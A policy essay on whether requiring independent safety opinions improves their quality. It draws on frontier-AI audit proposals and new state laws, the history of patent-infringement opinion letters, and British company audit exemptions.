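# Mandatory Independent Safety Opinions and the Quality of External Assessments

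## What an independent safety opinion is and what a requirement changes

A safety opinion is an expert's written judgement on whether a product, system or practice is safe or meets a stated standard. Engineers write such opinions about dams, and testing laboratories write them about toys and medical devices. Lawyers' opinions on whether a new product infringes a patent follow the same arrangement, though they concern lawfulness rather than safety. The developer is the company that makes or runs what is being judged, and the assessor is the person or firm that gives the opinion. External assessment is a broader term for any evaluation, audit or review by people outside the developer, including those that report test results without giving a verdict.

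Some laws require a developer to get an outside opinion, while others let the developer choose. Assessment of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, is starting to move from voluntary to required. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Such a requirement will almost certainly raise coverage, the share of developers that undergo assessment. It is much less clear whether the opinions will become more accurate or change anyone's decisions.

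### The parts of an opinion

"Externally tested" could refer to several kinds of assessment, which often address a narrower question than whether a system is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies, separates verification from evaluation. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as that a training run used a certain amount of computing power. Evaluation means measuring the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Some engagements involve no judgement on the developer's safety claims. For example, the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes assessors who supplement the developer's own staff by designing a test in a specialised field or by providing extra staff during a busy period.

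The assessor also needs a standard. A dam engineer can compare a slope with a minimum safety factor, but AI assessors mostly have no comparable standard. Brundage and colleagues note that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and generally require only that a company have some kind of safety policy. The assessor may therefore have to judge the developer against the developer's own policy. A favourable opinion then means that the company followed that policy, which may demand little.

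The less access an assessor has, the more its conclusion rests on trust in the company. An assessor may see only what a customer sees, or may also be able to examine the model's internal workings, read incident reports and meeting minutes, and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much access the assessor had. At the lower levels, the assessor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the assessor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

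The same proposal would have the assessor state a conclusion and any reservations, list what the work left out and why (such as limited resources or refused access), and give enough reasoning that another assessor with the same access could reach a similar conclusion. The assessor would also state the conditions under which the opinion is valid, because developers change AI systems so often that an accurate finding can mislead within days or weeks. California has put part of this into law. AB 1405, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires an AI audit report to describe the audit's limitations and include a signed and dated compliance statement, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

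### Independence of appointment, payment and judgement

"Independent" can refer to who picks the assessor, who pays, or whether the assessor can reach an unwelcome conclusion without suffering for it. An assessor can be independent in one of these senses but not another. Someone the company chose and pays can still report honestly, and someone a regulator appointed can be too timid to do so.

California's SB 813, a companion to AB 1405, creates a class of state-designated AI auditors. One clause allows an auditor to charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, as long as the fee does not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A separate clause requires the auditor to reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The act does not take away the company's choice of auditor.

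A fee that does not vary with the result removes only the most direct incentive. Brundage and colleagues point out that the assessor may still suspect that its next contract, or early access to the next model, depends on favourable findings. Independence rules in other fields often treat a firm's independence as at risk when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A specialist AI assessor would struggle to stay under either figure because there are so few frontier developers to work for. Assessors can also depend on developers for access, and one whose whole business is testing unreleased models could hardly survive without official relationships with developers. By contrast, in the discussion around *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* on the forum LessWrong, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote that losing such relationships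 would be a nuisance to the group but would not threaten its existence.

A client with the power to appoint an assessor can also replace one, which allows opinion shopping, the practice of choosing or changing an assessor to get a favourable opinion. Still, assessors sometimes exercise sound judgement even when the client is paying them. The law professor Frank Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, retells a story from the early history of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester. A manufacturer whose product had passed gave each of four engineers a $4,000 watch. The engineers told the laboratory's president, and after a stormy hour in the president's office the manufacturer left with all four watches.

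### The range of legal designs

At one end, the developer is free to choose whether to commission an opinion. It does so if customers, insurers or investors make it worth the money, and the choice has no legal consequences.

A safe harbour adds legal protection as a reward for developers that obtain an assessment. An earlier version of SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves alongside the later ones, contained a strong safe harbour. If an approved private body had certified an AI model at the time it injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person rebutted the presumption. Legislators dropped this provision. Under the enacted text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit, which is a far weaker incentive and whose exact meaning is still unclear. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad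 liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

An adverse-inference rule replaces the reward with a penalty. If a party does not produce an opinion, a court may infer that the opinion was, or would have been, unfavorable, as American courts once did in patent cases. The rule does not require anyone to obtain an opinion, but it makes going without one risky.

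An outright requirement, such as the one in Illinois, leaves developers no choice. Governments can also impose a partial requirement through procurement, by buying only from developers that have undergone an audit. Brundage and colleagues favour this as a middle course but concede that it does not reach developers that sell nothing to the state.

The most intrusive design is a duty to obtain an opinion from an assessor whom the state chooses. Researchers tested a version of it on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. This design prevents developers from shopping for a favourable opinion, but its success depends on whether the state can recognise a competent assessor.

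Two laws at the same point on this scale can still attach different consequences to an unfavourable opinion. If the developer only has to obtain an opinion and file it, an unfavourable one is an embarrassment. But when a developer may not sell anything without a favourable opinion, an unfavourable one could close the business, so the developer will put more pressure on the assessor.

### Quality and use

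A good opinion is accurate, broad enough in scope and candid. The best test of accuracy is a re-check, a second, independent measurement of the same thing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a body overseeing AI auditors could have a separate auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. They would also track whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, though agreement is weaker proof, since two assessors who use the same faulty test will agree. Faulty tests are a real concern in AI, where repeating a measurement reliably is much harder than it is for chimney smoke. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

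Scope matters because an assessor can accurately answer a trivial question. Candour is how closely what the assessor wrote matches what they found. An assessor can measure correctly and then soften the wording, and a re-check of the measurements alone would miss this.

An opinion is used when somebody acts on it: the developer repairs a fault or delays a release, a regulator intervenes, a court gives the opinion weight, or a buyer chooses another supplier. Use is separate from quality, because people can ignore an excellent opinion and the law can force them to act on a poor one. In February 1936 the US Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised the national banks, barred them from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, so banks had to act on the ratings whether or not they predicted anything. Partnoy reports that more than 1,000 of roughly 2,000 listed bond issues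 failed the test.

### The case for a requirement and the case against it

The main argument for a requirement is that it reaches developers that would otherwise have avoided scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues argue that when participation is selective, responsible developers bear the cost of audits while the public remains exposed to the least responsible developers. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms*, by Dedman, Kausar and Lennox, sets out a common economic justification for compulsory audits, which treats them as a public good. Lenders and suppliers can learn from a company's audit without paying for it, so companies may buy fewer audits than would be good for everyone.

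A requirement may also give assessors a legal basis for their work. AI developers now largely set the conditions under which outsiders examine their models, and an assessor who hopes to see the next model has reason to stay on good terms with the developer. A statute could change that, but it would also have to grant assessors access, because a developer could otherwise comply by hiring an assessor and showing them very little.

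But a requirement also removes signalling, which is what outsiders learn from a firm's choice to be assessed, apart from the assessment's contents. Clive Lennox, an accounting researcher, explained this for ISCA, the Singaporean accountants' institute, with an example of two companies. Company A volunteers for an audit and company B does not, so a lender infers that A is more trustworthy. If the law requires both to be audited, the lender can no longer tell them apart this way. The best-known evidence on the size of this loss comes from British company audits.

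A requirement also brings in developers that want only the certificate. Unlike developers that want criticism and would pay for a searching assessment, they will look for the cheapest and least troublesome assessor, and assessors who oblige will win their business. Brundage and colleagues, who generally favour wider auditing, also warn that if demand grows faster than the supply of competent auditors, it encourages auditors to churn out low-quality audits.

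Partnoy's objection, drawn from credit ratings, is the most developed because he explains how an assessor could prosper while its opinions got worse. A rating agency grades bonds by the likelihood that the borrower will repay. In the usual account, the agency depends on its reputation, since investors would stop relying on misleading grades and borrowers would then stop paying for them. Partnoy asked what happens once regulators write the grades into law, and used an imaginary meat-grading firm, Upton, to work out the answer.

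Upton, a firm that grades meat, can stay in business as long as its grades are worth more to meat buyers than they cost to produce. At first that value comes entirely from the information in the grades, so careless grading reduces it and eventually ruins the firm. Then the Department of Agriculture rules that people may buy only meat with a Grade A seal from an approved grader. The grades are now also valuable as permission to trade, so they can be worth more than they cost even if the information becomes almost worthless. Upton can pass meat padded with fat and filler as long as the department keeps the firm on its approved list. Partnoy calls the value of this permission a "regulatory license". A private firm, rather than the regulator, decides what the rule means for each customer and sells that decision.

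The argument depends on the regulator being slow to notice bad grades, and it is strongest where few graders are approved. Credit rating fits rather well. American financial rules relied on ratings from officially recognised agencies from the 1970s, and only three of these agencies remained by the end of 2000, as the economist Lawrence White told the US Senate's banking committee after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The agencies' overoptimistic ratings of mortgage securities were central to that crisis. Congress legislated in 2010 to correct the problem, but Partnoy (2017) argued in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that regulators had consistently thwarted the reform.

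It is less clear how widely this lesson applies. Partnoy's historical evidence is mostly about timing. Ratings became more important in the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s, when regulators relied on them, and not when they had become more informative. This suggests that regulation mattered, but the agencies also took fees from the borrowers they rated, which would have tempted them to be lenient with or without a rule. Partnoy also offers a partial counterexample in Underwriters Laboratories, which insurance companies founded in 1901 and which won consumers' trust without legal backing. By the 1990s it was testing 75,000 products, and the federal workplace-safety agency had written it into its rules. The agency later opened its list to other laboratories, and by July 1993 it recognized ten. A longer list reduces each assessor's power over price, but it also gives a developer more places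 to shop for a favorable opinion.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Of 100 developers, 70 are sound and 30 are unsound. Assessors pass every sound developer they assess and wrongly pass 20% of the unsound ones. If opinions are voluntary, 50 sound developers and 5 unsound ones commission one. If opinions are required, all 100 do. The last column shows what happens if opinions are required and pressure from developers raises the share of unsound developers who pass to 80%.

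| | Free choice | Duty, equal accuracy | Duty, assessors under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that undergo assessment | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Unsound developers that wrongly pass | 1 of 5 | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| All developers that pass | 51 | 76 | 94 |
| Sound developers as a share of passes | 98% | 92% | 74% |
| Unsound developers caught | 4 | 24 | 6 |

With equal accuracy, the duty catches six times as many unsound developers as free choice does, though the certificate becomes slightly less informative. Under pressure, most of that gain disappears. If w is the rate of wrongful passes, the duty catches 30 × (1 − w) unsound developers, which is more than the 4 caught under free choice until w reaches about 87%. Near that rate, however, the certificate is close to worthless as a guide for buyers, because about one holder in four is unsound, compared with one in 51 under free choice.

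Under free choice, 45 developers have no opinion, and 25 of them (56%) are unsound, compared with 30% of the whole population. A buyer who deals only with developers that have a favourable opinion therefore avoids 29 of the 30 unsound developers (the 25 without an opinion and the 4 that failed), but also turns away 20 sound ones. Under the duty with equal accuracy, the same buyer avoids 24 unsound developers and turns away no sound ones. With assessors under pressure, the buyer avoids 6. Free choice can therefore protect buyers very well, but only if they notice a missing opinion and act on it. If they ignore missing opinions, it protects them from 4 of the 30 unsound developers.

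The example leaves out at least one effect that would favour a duty. A real developer that expects an outside review may fix its faults beforehand, but the developers in the example never change.

### Why voluntary and required assessments are hard to compare

Suppose a researcher knows only the pass rates in this example. Among volunteers, 51 of 55 pass, or 93%. Under the duty, 76% pass if assessors remain equally accurate. The assessors seem to have become stricter, but they haven't changed; the rate fell because the duty brought in more unsound developers. If assessors are under pressure, 94% pass under the duty. Because this is almost the same as the voluntary figure, the researcher might conclude that nothing had changed, even though the rate of wrongful passes had quadrupled.

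Accident records are misleading in the same way. Of the 55 volunteers, 91% are sound, compared with 44% of the 45 others, so the volunteers would have fewer accidents even if nobody had read the opinions. This is the selection problem. Firms that volunteer for an assessment already differ from firms that do not, and anyone who makes a plain comparison will credit the assessment, or blame the requirement, for that difference.

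Researchers can avoid this problem in several ways. They can follow the same firms through a change in the law. *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (Lennox and Pittman) does this by concentrating on British companies that were audited both before and after audits became voluntary. Researchers can also assign assessors to firms at random, or re-check a random sample of the opinions under each regime, which measures w directly regardless of which firms volunteered.

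## Patent law: the duty to obtain a lawyer's opinion

US federal judges created a duty to obtain a lawyer's opinion on patent infringement in 1983, strengthened it in 1986 and dismantled it between 2004 and 2007. Researchers have counted court decisions under each version of the rule, so patent law provides an unusually long record of what happened to opinions as the pressure to obtain them rose and fell.

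### Willful infringement and triple damages

A patent owner can stop others from making, using or selling the patented invention. A company that infringes without knowing about the patent still owes the owner at least a reasonable royalty, roughly what a licence would have cost. The company's state of mind matters only when a court decides whether to increase the damages, which Section 284 of the Patent Act allows up to three times the compensation. Before 1836 tripling was automatic. Since then judges have had a choice, and they have consistently kept increases for "willful" infringement, meaning especially wrongful infringement, as Seaman and Rantanen (2015) explained in *Brief Amicus Curiae of Intellectual Property Professors in Support of Neither Party*, filed with the Supreme Court.

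In a jury trial, the jury decides whether the infringement was willful, and the judge then decides whether to increase the damages and by how much. *An Empirical Study* (Sandrik, 2021) puts the median patent damages award at around $10 million, so full tripling would typically add $20 million. Congress never defined willfulness, and the duty to obtain an opinion began as one court's attempt to do so.

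### The eight-sentence memo

In 1973 the construction company Morrison-Knudsen was bidding to lay a sewer pipe on the seabed off Sand Island, Hawaii. Underwater Devices owned patents on a method and an apparatus for laying pipe under water, and it offered every bidder a licence for $200,000. Morrison-Knudsen won the contract and refused the licence. A trial court later held that it had willfully infringed the patents, set damages at $200,000 and tripled them.

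Morrison-Knudsen's answer to the charge of willfulness was that it had taken legal advice. The advice came from A. J. Schlanger, a lawyer on its own staff, and the appeal court quoted it at length in the Federal Circuit's *Underwater Devices Inc. v. Morrison-Knudsen Co., Inc* (1983). In December 1973 Schlanger sent a regional manager a single sentence, to the effect that the company could use an older system without paying anyone if none of the patents in a recent search described it. A fuller memo followed in May 1974, with three reasons for refusing to pay:

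- A magazine article from 1951 had described the technique closely enough to make the patents invalid.
- Even if it had not, the patented technique was only a further development of what the article described.
- Courts had recently found patents invalid in about 80% of infringement cases.

Schlanger, who was not a patent attorney, advised the company to refuse even to discuss a royalty, and remarked that by suing, Underwater Devices "might kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In a postscript, Schlanger noted that Underwater Devices had apparently not consulted a patent attorney yet.

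The first two reasons are real legal arguments, since an earlier publication can invalidate a patent. But Schlanger did not compare the article with the patents' claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers. The memo also did not address whether Morrison-Knudsen's method fell within those claims. The third reason would have applied equally to any patent in the country.

The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in patent cases, upheld the finding of willfulness. It held that a company with actual notice of another's patent has "an affirmative duty to exercise due care" to find out whether it is infringing, including by obtaining competent legal advice before starting any activity that might infringe. *What Does It Mean to be Willful?* (Hingtgen, 2017) reports that the judges faulted the legal advice because the lawyer had no patent training, the advice came after the infringement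 had begun, and the remarks were "bald, conclusory, and unsupported". A proper opinion would have tested the patents' validity against their file history (the record of the applicant's dealings with the patent office) and compared the company's method with the claims.

Schlanger's third reason also shows why the judges wanted a duty. According to Hingtgen, they were worried about companies that openly copied an invention and gambled on winning if the owner sued. On the memo's odds, a company that refused a $200,000 licence had an 80% chance of escaping, so it could expect to pay $40,000 on average, leaving legal costs aside. Even if damages were certain to be tripled when the company lost, the average would have risen only to $120,000, still less than the licence. So tripling alone could not make copying unprofitable, and it would have deterred companies even less if they could avoid it with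 a hasty memo. A duty to take advice beforehand would at least force a company to look at the patent while it could still change its plans.

Three years later, in *Kloster Speedsteel v. Crucible* (1986), the Federal Circuit added the adverse inference. If an accused company kept silent about its legal advice, the court could conclude that it had either obtained none or been told that it would be infringing. In 1994 the Federal Circuit still described a favourable opinion as a single factor, "albeit an important one", and a company whose product did not infringe faced no penalty for lacking one. But in practice companies treated opinions as necessary, and an industry grew up to write them.

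### How judges tested an opinion

*A Matter of Opinion* (Lee, 2010) describes two kinds of opinion a company could buy. A clearance opinion comes early in a product's development and surveys the patents that might block it, possibly hundreds. It is expensive, but it lets engineers design around a problem before changes become costly. The other kind responds to a specific threat, usually a letter from a patent owner. The lawyer interprets each claim using the patent, its file history and earlier publications, then compares it with the product as a court would. The lawyer may also search for older publications that could invalidate the patent.

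After Underwater Devices, judges examined how the lawyer had prepared the opinion. They asked whether the author had patent training and had read the file history. In a 1998 case, the Federal Circuit considered whether the company had given its lawyer all the relevant facts, because even a careful analysis is of little use if it relies on an incomplete description. Judges also considered timing, since advice that arrives after a product is on sale cannot have informed the decision to sell it. They were wary of opinions from in-house lawyers, and in one case regarded an in-house lawyer's oral opinion as lacking objectivity.

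These tests set a minimum standard for the quality of the work, which Schlanger's memo did not meet. They did not test accuracy. By the time a court considers willfulness, it has normally decided that the patent is valid and that the company infringed it, so a letter that concluded otherwise was wrong. The judges had to ask whether a sensible company could have relied on it anyway. That approach allows for honest mistakes, but a lawyer could pass every test with a long, well-researched letter that argued only one side.

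### Letters written for the courtroom

By many accounts, lawyers did just that. *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (Lemley and Tangri, 2003) described the letters as pseudo-legal advice that both lawyer and client recognised as a construct. Hingtgen quotes a practitioner who complained in the same year that lawyers now wrote opinions as "future court exhibits". Lee adds that shrewd companies asked only for a favourable letter, and went without if they could not get one. Some lawyers wrote a reassuring letter but told the client the real risk in person. The jury saw only the letter, at least until someone questioned the lawyer under oath.

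The courts' tests did little to prevent opinion shopping, because the accused company still chose and paid the lawyer and decided whether anybody else would see the result. People who knew the business well complained that this corrupted the advice, but their complaints don't show how many opinion letters were misleading.

Lawyers also had to consider attorney–client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. A company had to waive this protection to use its opinion in court, but if it didn't, it faced the adverse inference. Disclosing the opinion showed the patent owner the defence in advance, and if the company argued something different at trial, the owner could claim that it had ignored its own lawyer. In 2006 the Federal Circuit held that the waiver extended to all other communications on the same subject, and some trial judges applied it even to the lawyers conducting the case.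 The patent owner could therefore obtain an email expressing doubt about the official opinion, which was a good reason not to put such doubts in writing.

The rule was supposed to produce careful advice, but it made it dangerous for lawyers to be candid. Lemley and Tangri argued that a competent lawyer could practically no longer tell a client to avoid a competitor's patent. That may be too strong, because a lawyer could still say so aloud, but a written warning was certainly a liability.

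The opinions were also expensive. Lemley and Tangri estimated $20,000 to $100,000 per patent, a figure that Lee and Hingtgen both repeat. A patent owner could trigger the duty with a carefully worded letter that did not threaten a lawsuit, and some large companies received hundreds of such letters a year. If a company received 200, each about one patent, a full set of opinions would have cost between $4 million and $20 million. In practice, companies' in-house lawyers sorted the letters and typically sought outside opinions only where infringement seemed a reasonable possibility. A small company with one threatening letter had less room for such judgement. It could pay for the opinion, buy a licence it might not need, or drop the product.

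### How the duty ended

In *Knorr-Bremse v. Dana* (2004) the Federal Circuit abolished the adverse inference, so an accused company could stay silent without the court inferring that a lawyer's opinion was unfavorable. The judges wrote that the inference put "inappropriate burdens on the attorney-client relationship", and that the widespread disregard for patents that had once justified it was over. But they left the duty of care in place. The company still had to show that it had taken care, and a lawyer's letter remained the obvious way to do so. Lemley and Tangri had foreseen this a year earlier, when they argued that abolishing the disclosure rule would not be a sufficient cure.

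The Federal Circuit unanimously ended the duty itself to obtain an opinion in *In re Seagate Technology* (2007), overruling *Underwater Devices*. Seagate had asked the court to intervene after a magistrate judge gave it five business days to comply with disclosure orders, according to a Federalist Society account. The Federal Circuit also replaced the definition of willfulness with a two-step test. The patent owner first had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, an objectively high likelihood that the company had infringed a valid patent, regardless of what the company had believed. If the owner succeeded, a court then asked whether the company knew or should have known of the risk.

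The first step made an opinion obtained before launch nearly useless as a defence. A company could defeat the charge with any reasonable argument its trial lawyers thought of years later, even if nobody had considered the patent when the product went on sale.

Trial judges still disagreed about whether a jury could hear that a company had no lawyer's opinion. Congress settled the matter in 2011 with section 298 of the Patent Act, which bars patent owners from using a company's failure to obtain legal advice, or to present it in court, as proof of willfulness. Section 298 is the opposite of the Kloster rule and is still in force.

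The Supreme Court rejected the Seagate test in *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016). Halo's lawyer had written to Pulse in 2002 to offer a licence, and wrote again a few months later to suggest that Pulse might be infringing. A Pulse engineer studied the patents for two hours and concluded that they were invalid, and Pulse kept selling its products. A jury found it highly probable that the infringement was willful, but Pulse avoided enhanced damages because its lawyers later produced a reasonable argument. In the companion case, a jury heard that the medical-device company Zimmer had "all-but instructed" its designers to copy a competitor's products. The justices unanimously held that culpability depends on what a company knew when it acted.

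Pulse's two-hour review is also awkward for defenders of the old duty. The duty and the adverse inference were both in force at the time, yet Pulse made no other assessment before it continued selling its products.

Since Halo, an opinion has been voluntary but potentially useful again as evidence of what the company believed at the time. In a paper summarised in Comparative Patent Remedies' *Feldman and Lemley on Treble Damages After Halo* (2016), Michael Feldman and Mark Lemley included the role of opinion letters among the questions the justices had left open. Justice Breyer, in a separate opinion in Halo, stressed that section 298 still applied and that the price of an opinion letter could stop a small business from getting started. Some commentators expected the letters to become common again, but Sandrik saw no resurgence in the decisions up to 2020. They have not disappeared, however,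 and Mayer Brown's *7 key takeaways for litigating willful patent infringement* (2022) lists the reasonableness of the company's opinion among seven issues that the parties dispute.

### What the case counts show

Kimberly Moore, then a law professor and later chief judge of the Federal Circuit, did the main study of the period while the duty was in force. Moore examined patent cases that ended in 1999 or 2000 and found that the patent owner had alleged willfulness in the original complaint in 92.3% of 1,721 cases. The allegation was easy to add, and it put pressure on the accused company to reveal its legal advice. Courts ruled on willfulness in only 143 cases in those two years. Moore then extended the count of willfulness rulings back to 1983.

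Hingtgen, citing Moore's figures, reports that courts found willfulness in 51% of the decisions where the company presented a lawyer's opinion and in 63% of those where it did not. The opinion made no difference in jury trials. Judges sitting without a jury found willfulness in 45% of trials with an opinion and 84% of those without one. There were 48 such trials in 1999 and 2000, and the percentages fit if 13 of 29 companies with an opinion lost on willfulness, as did 16 of 19 without one. The numbers are small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance.

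Judges were applying a rule that required them to count a missing letter against the company, which would produce a gap even if they thought little of the letters. The gap therefore does not by itself show that judges found the letters persuasive. The selection problem applies as well, since a company that hides its opinion may have received an unfavorable one.

Christopher Seaman repeated the exercise in *Willful Patent Infringement and Enhanced Damages After In Re Seagate* (2012), which covered 309 trial-court decisions from September 2004 to July 2010, about half of them from after the Seagate ruling. In the later group, courts found willfulness in 43% of cases with an opinion (13 of 30) and 44% of cases without one (47 of 106). These counts come from a draft discussed in 271 Patent Blog's *Empirical Study on Willfulness Post-Seagate* (2011). A substantial defence at trial mattered far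 more. Courts found willfulness in 5 of the 40 cases that had one and in 55 of the 96 that did not, as one would expect under the Seagate test.

Hingtgen reads the 43% and 44% as evidence that opinions had stopped mattering. But the sample included only 30 opinions, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 20 percentage points in either direction. Seaman's result is therefore compatible both with no effect and with the 12-point overall gap that Moore found under the duty.

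About 60% of companies presented an opinion in Moore's trials before judges, compared with 22% in Seaman's cases after Seagate. The two samples differ, since Seaman's includes jury trials and rulings before trial. A company may also obtain an opinion and keep it confidential. Still, a drop of that size suggests that many companies had been presenting opinions because presenting none would have hurt their defense.

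Sandrik continued the series with decisions from 2010 to 2020, and identified 260 out of more than 7,000 that finally settled whether infringement was willful. The combined results of the three studies are as follows.

| Period | Rule on opinions | Decisions that found willfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1999 | Duty, with adverse inference from 1986 | 64% |
| September 2004–August 2007 | Duty, no adverse inference | 48% |
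| August 2007–July 2010 | No duty, Seagate test | 37% |
| January 2010–June 2016 | No duty, Seagate test, section 298 from 2011 | 37% |
| July 2016–December 2020 | No duty, Halo test, section 298 | 65% |

The definition of willfulness seems to have mattered more than the rule on opinions. The rate fell from 64% to 37% after courts abolished first the inference and then the duty, and Seaman thought that Knorr-Bremse might have had the larger effect of the two decisions. But in the last row, after the definition changed, the rate is back at its old level, even though the inference and the duty stayed abolished.

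The shares of cases decided by judges and by juries also changed. Moore found no case in 1999 or 2000 in which a judge decided willfulness before trial. Such rulings made up 17% of Seaman's cases before Seagate and 27% afterwards, and they mostly go against the patent owner. After Halo they became rarer again, and juries, which are much more likely to find willfulness, decided more of the cases. If judges and juries had kept their earlier shares of Sandrik's cases, the rate of willfulness findings after Halo would have been about 51% instead of 65%, so the change in who decided accounts for roughly half of the increase.

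It is unclear whether Halo also made judges more willing to increase damages. Sandrik reports that the share of damages decisions in which they did so rose from 60.3% to 69.0%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The underlying counts also look transposed. They show 68 damages decisions before Halo but only 53 findings of willfulness, and each decision required such a finding. If the two rows are the wrong way round, the rate fell slightly.

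Opinions may matter most at this last stage. Judges credited the company with good faith in only six of Sandrik's damages decisions, but in all six they declined to increase the award. In one case, from 2019, the company had two opinion letters totaling 70 pages, and witnesses testified that it routinely sought such advice before launching a product. The jury still found willful infringement, but the judge accepted that the company had honestly believed the patent was invalid and did not increase the damages.

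These studies don't measure how accurate the opinions were. Moore, Seaman and Sandrik recorded how courts treated the opinions, and the ones that reached court were not representative. When a lawyer correctly advises that a product does not infringe, the patent owner may never sue, or may settle cheaply or lose, and no court then needs to rule on willfulness. When a lawyer correctly advises that it does infringe, the company may redesign the product or buy a licence, and that opinion doesn't appear in the data either. The letters in these studies are therefore mostly favourable ones that turned out to be wrong. To show whether the duty improved the advice, independent patent lawyers would have to repeat the analysis for letters from before and after the duty ended, without knowing how the disputes turned out.

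### Ignoring patents

The duty of care began when a company learned of a patent, so companies had a reason to avoid learning about patents. Lawyers told engineers not to read them, and some firms made this a policy. Judge Dyk, dissenting in part in Knorr-Bremse, observed that the duty had "fostered a reluctance to review patents". Lemley later wrote that "virtually everyone" ignores patents. Not reading patents defeats one purpose of the patent system, which gives inventors exclusive rights in exchange for publishing their inventions so that others can learn from them.

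The duty's weakness was that it applied only to companies that knew of a problem, which rewarded ignorance. Critics of AI liability raise a similar worry that developers might avoid investigating risks. A rule that applies to every company launching a product, or to every company once a year, does not create this incentive.

It is uncertain how much of the ignorance the duty caused, because the evidence is largely anecdotal and companies had other motives for not reading patents. Some industries face thousands of patents in language so obscure that reading them seems hopeless. Companies also kept the habit after the duty ended, because a patent owner must still show that a company knew of the patent to win increased damages. In 2017, a court held that although Samsung had copied Apple's product, it had not willfully infringed one Apple patent before the lawsuit, because it had not known of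 the patent.

Sandrik argues that ignoring patents is nevertheless poor protection. It does not prevent a lawsuit or reduce the ordinary damages, since accidental infringement is still infringement. It may not even prevent a finding of willfulness. In 2019 a court in Texas refused to dismiss a claim against the phone maker HTC, because a policy of forbidding employees to review other people's patents could amount to willful blindness, which courts can treat as knowledge. The risk of increased damages, which companies are trying to avoid, is also small. Of the 260 decisions Sandrik studied, only 70 ended in increased damages and 16 in full tripling.

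The argument about lawsuits and ordinary damages is sound, but the argument from the rarity of increased damages is weaker. Sandrik's cases do not show how companies that read patents fared compared with companies that did not, and increased damages might be rare partly because so many companies avoid reading patents. Most patent disputes also settle, and the threat of tripled damages can raise the settlement amount without appearing in a court's decision. Sandrik concedes that a company's ignorance still denies the patent owner an easy piece of evidence.

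As a remedy, Lemley and Tangri proposed treating infringement as willful only when a company adopts a technology knowing that it came from the patent owner. A company that had developed its product independently could then read any patent afterwards without needing a lawyer's opinion to protect itself. A company that knew of a patent and tried to design around it would still need a lawyer's advice, but only about the moment when it adopted the design, so it could keep its later conversations with its trial lawyers confidential.

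## Company audits: what happened when the requirement was lifted

Company audits leave a fuller record than patent opinions because companies file accounts every year, audited or not. Researchers could count only the patent opinions that reached a court. Between 1994 and 2004, Britain stopped requiring audits of many private companies. The United States still requires public companies to have their accounts audited, but it has repeatedly exempted some of them from a second requirement, an auditor's opinion on the procedures that keep those accounts accurate.

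An auditor is usually an accountancy firm that the company chooses and pays. The auditor tests the company's records and gives an opinion on its annual accounts. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, sets out the American standard, under which the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A favourable opinion is therefore not a guarantee, and a company that has one can still be badly run or a poor investment.

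### The British exemption

Until 1994, every British company had to have an audit. The government then exempted companies with an annual turnover of up to £90,000, and it raised the limit to £300,000 in 1997, £1 million in 2000 and £5.6 million in 2004. A limit on total assets applied as well. Accountancy bodies, whose members sell audits, objected that lenders and suppliers would lose confidence in unaudited accounts. Credit-rating agencies, which use the accounts to judge whether a company will pay its debts, had similar reservations.

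The 2004 increase is the most useful to researchers because it exempted businesses large enough to have lenders and credit ratings. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman used it to test whether compulsory audits hide information about companies. In ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, Lennox describes their sample of 5,139 small private companies, all of which needed an audit in 2003 and could choose in 2004. That year, 3,440 (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 (33%) dropped it.

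To isolate the effect of signalling, Lennox and Pittman looked first at the companies that kept the audit, since the only new information about them was that they had chosen it. These companies' credit ratings improved, even after the researchers adjusted for economic conditions and changes in each company's size and performance.

The 1,699 companies that dropped the audit received lower ratings. These downgrades are harder to interpret, because the companies had sent a bad signal and lost the auditor's assurance at the same time. If the raters were only sorting companies into better and worse risks, without becoming more optimistic or pessimistic overall, the upgrades and downgrades would cancel out. Twice as many companies kept the audit as dropped it, so the average downgrade would be about twice the average upgrade. A larger downgrade would point to lost assurance.

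The upgrades show that raters drew an inference from the companies' choice, but not that the inference was correct. To check that, a researcher would have to compare how many companies in each group later defaulted.

### What the fees show

Lennox and Pittman also compared what the companies had paid for their audits in 2003, when audits were still compulsory. Those that later opted out had paid £4,270 on average, and those that kept the audit had paid £5,680. Small companies have cheaper audits, but the difference remained highly significant after the researchers allowed for company size and for which firm did the work. Lennox interprets this to mean that the companies that opted out had been minimising the cost of an audit they never wanted.

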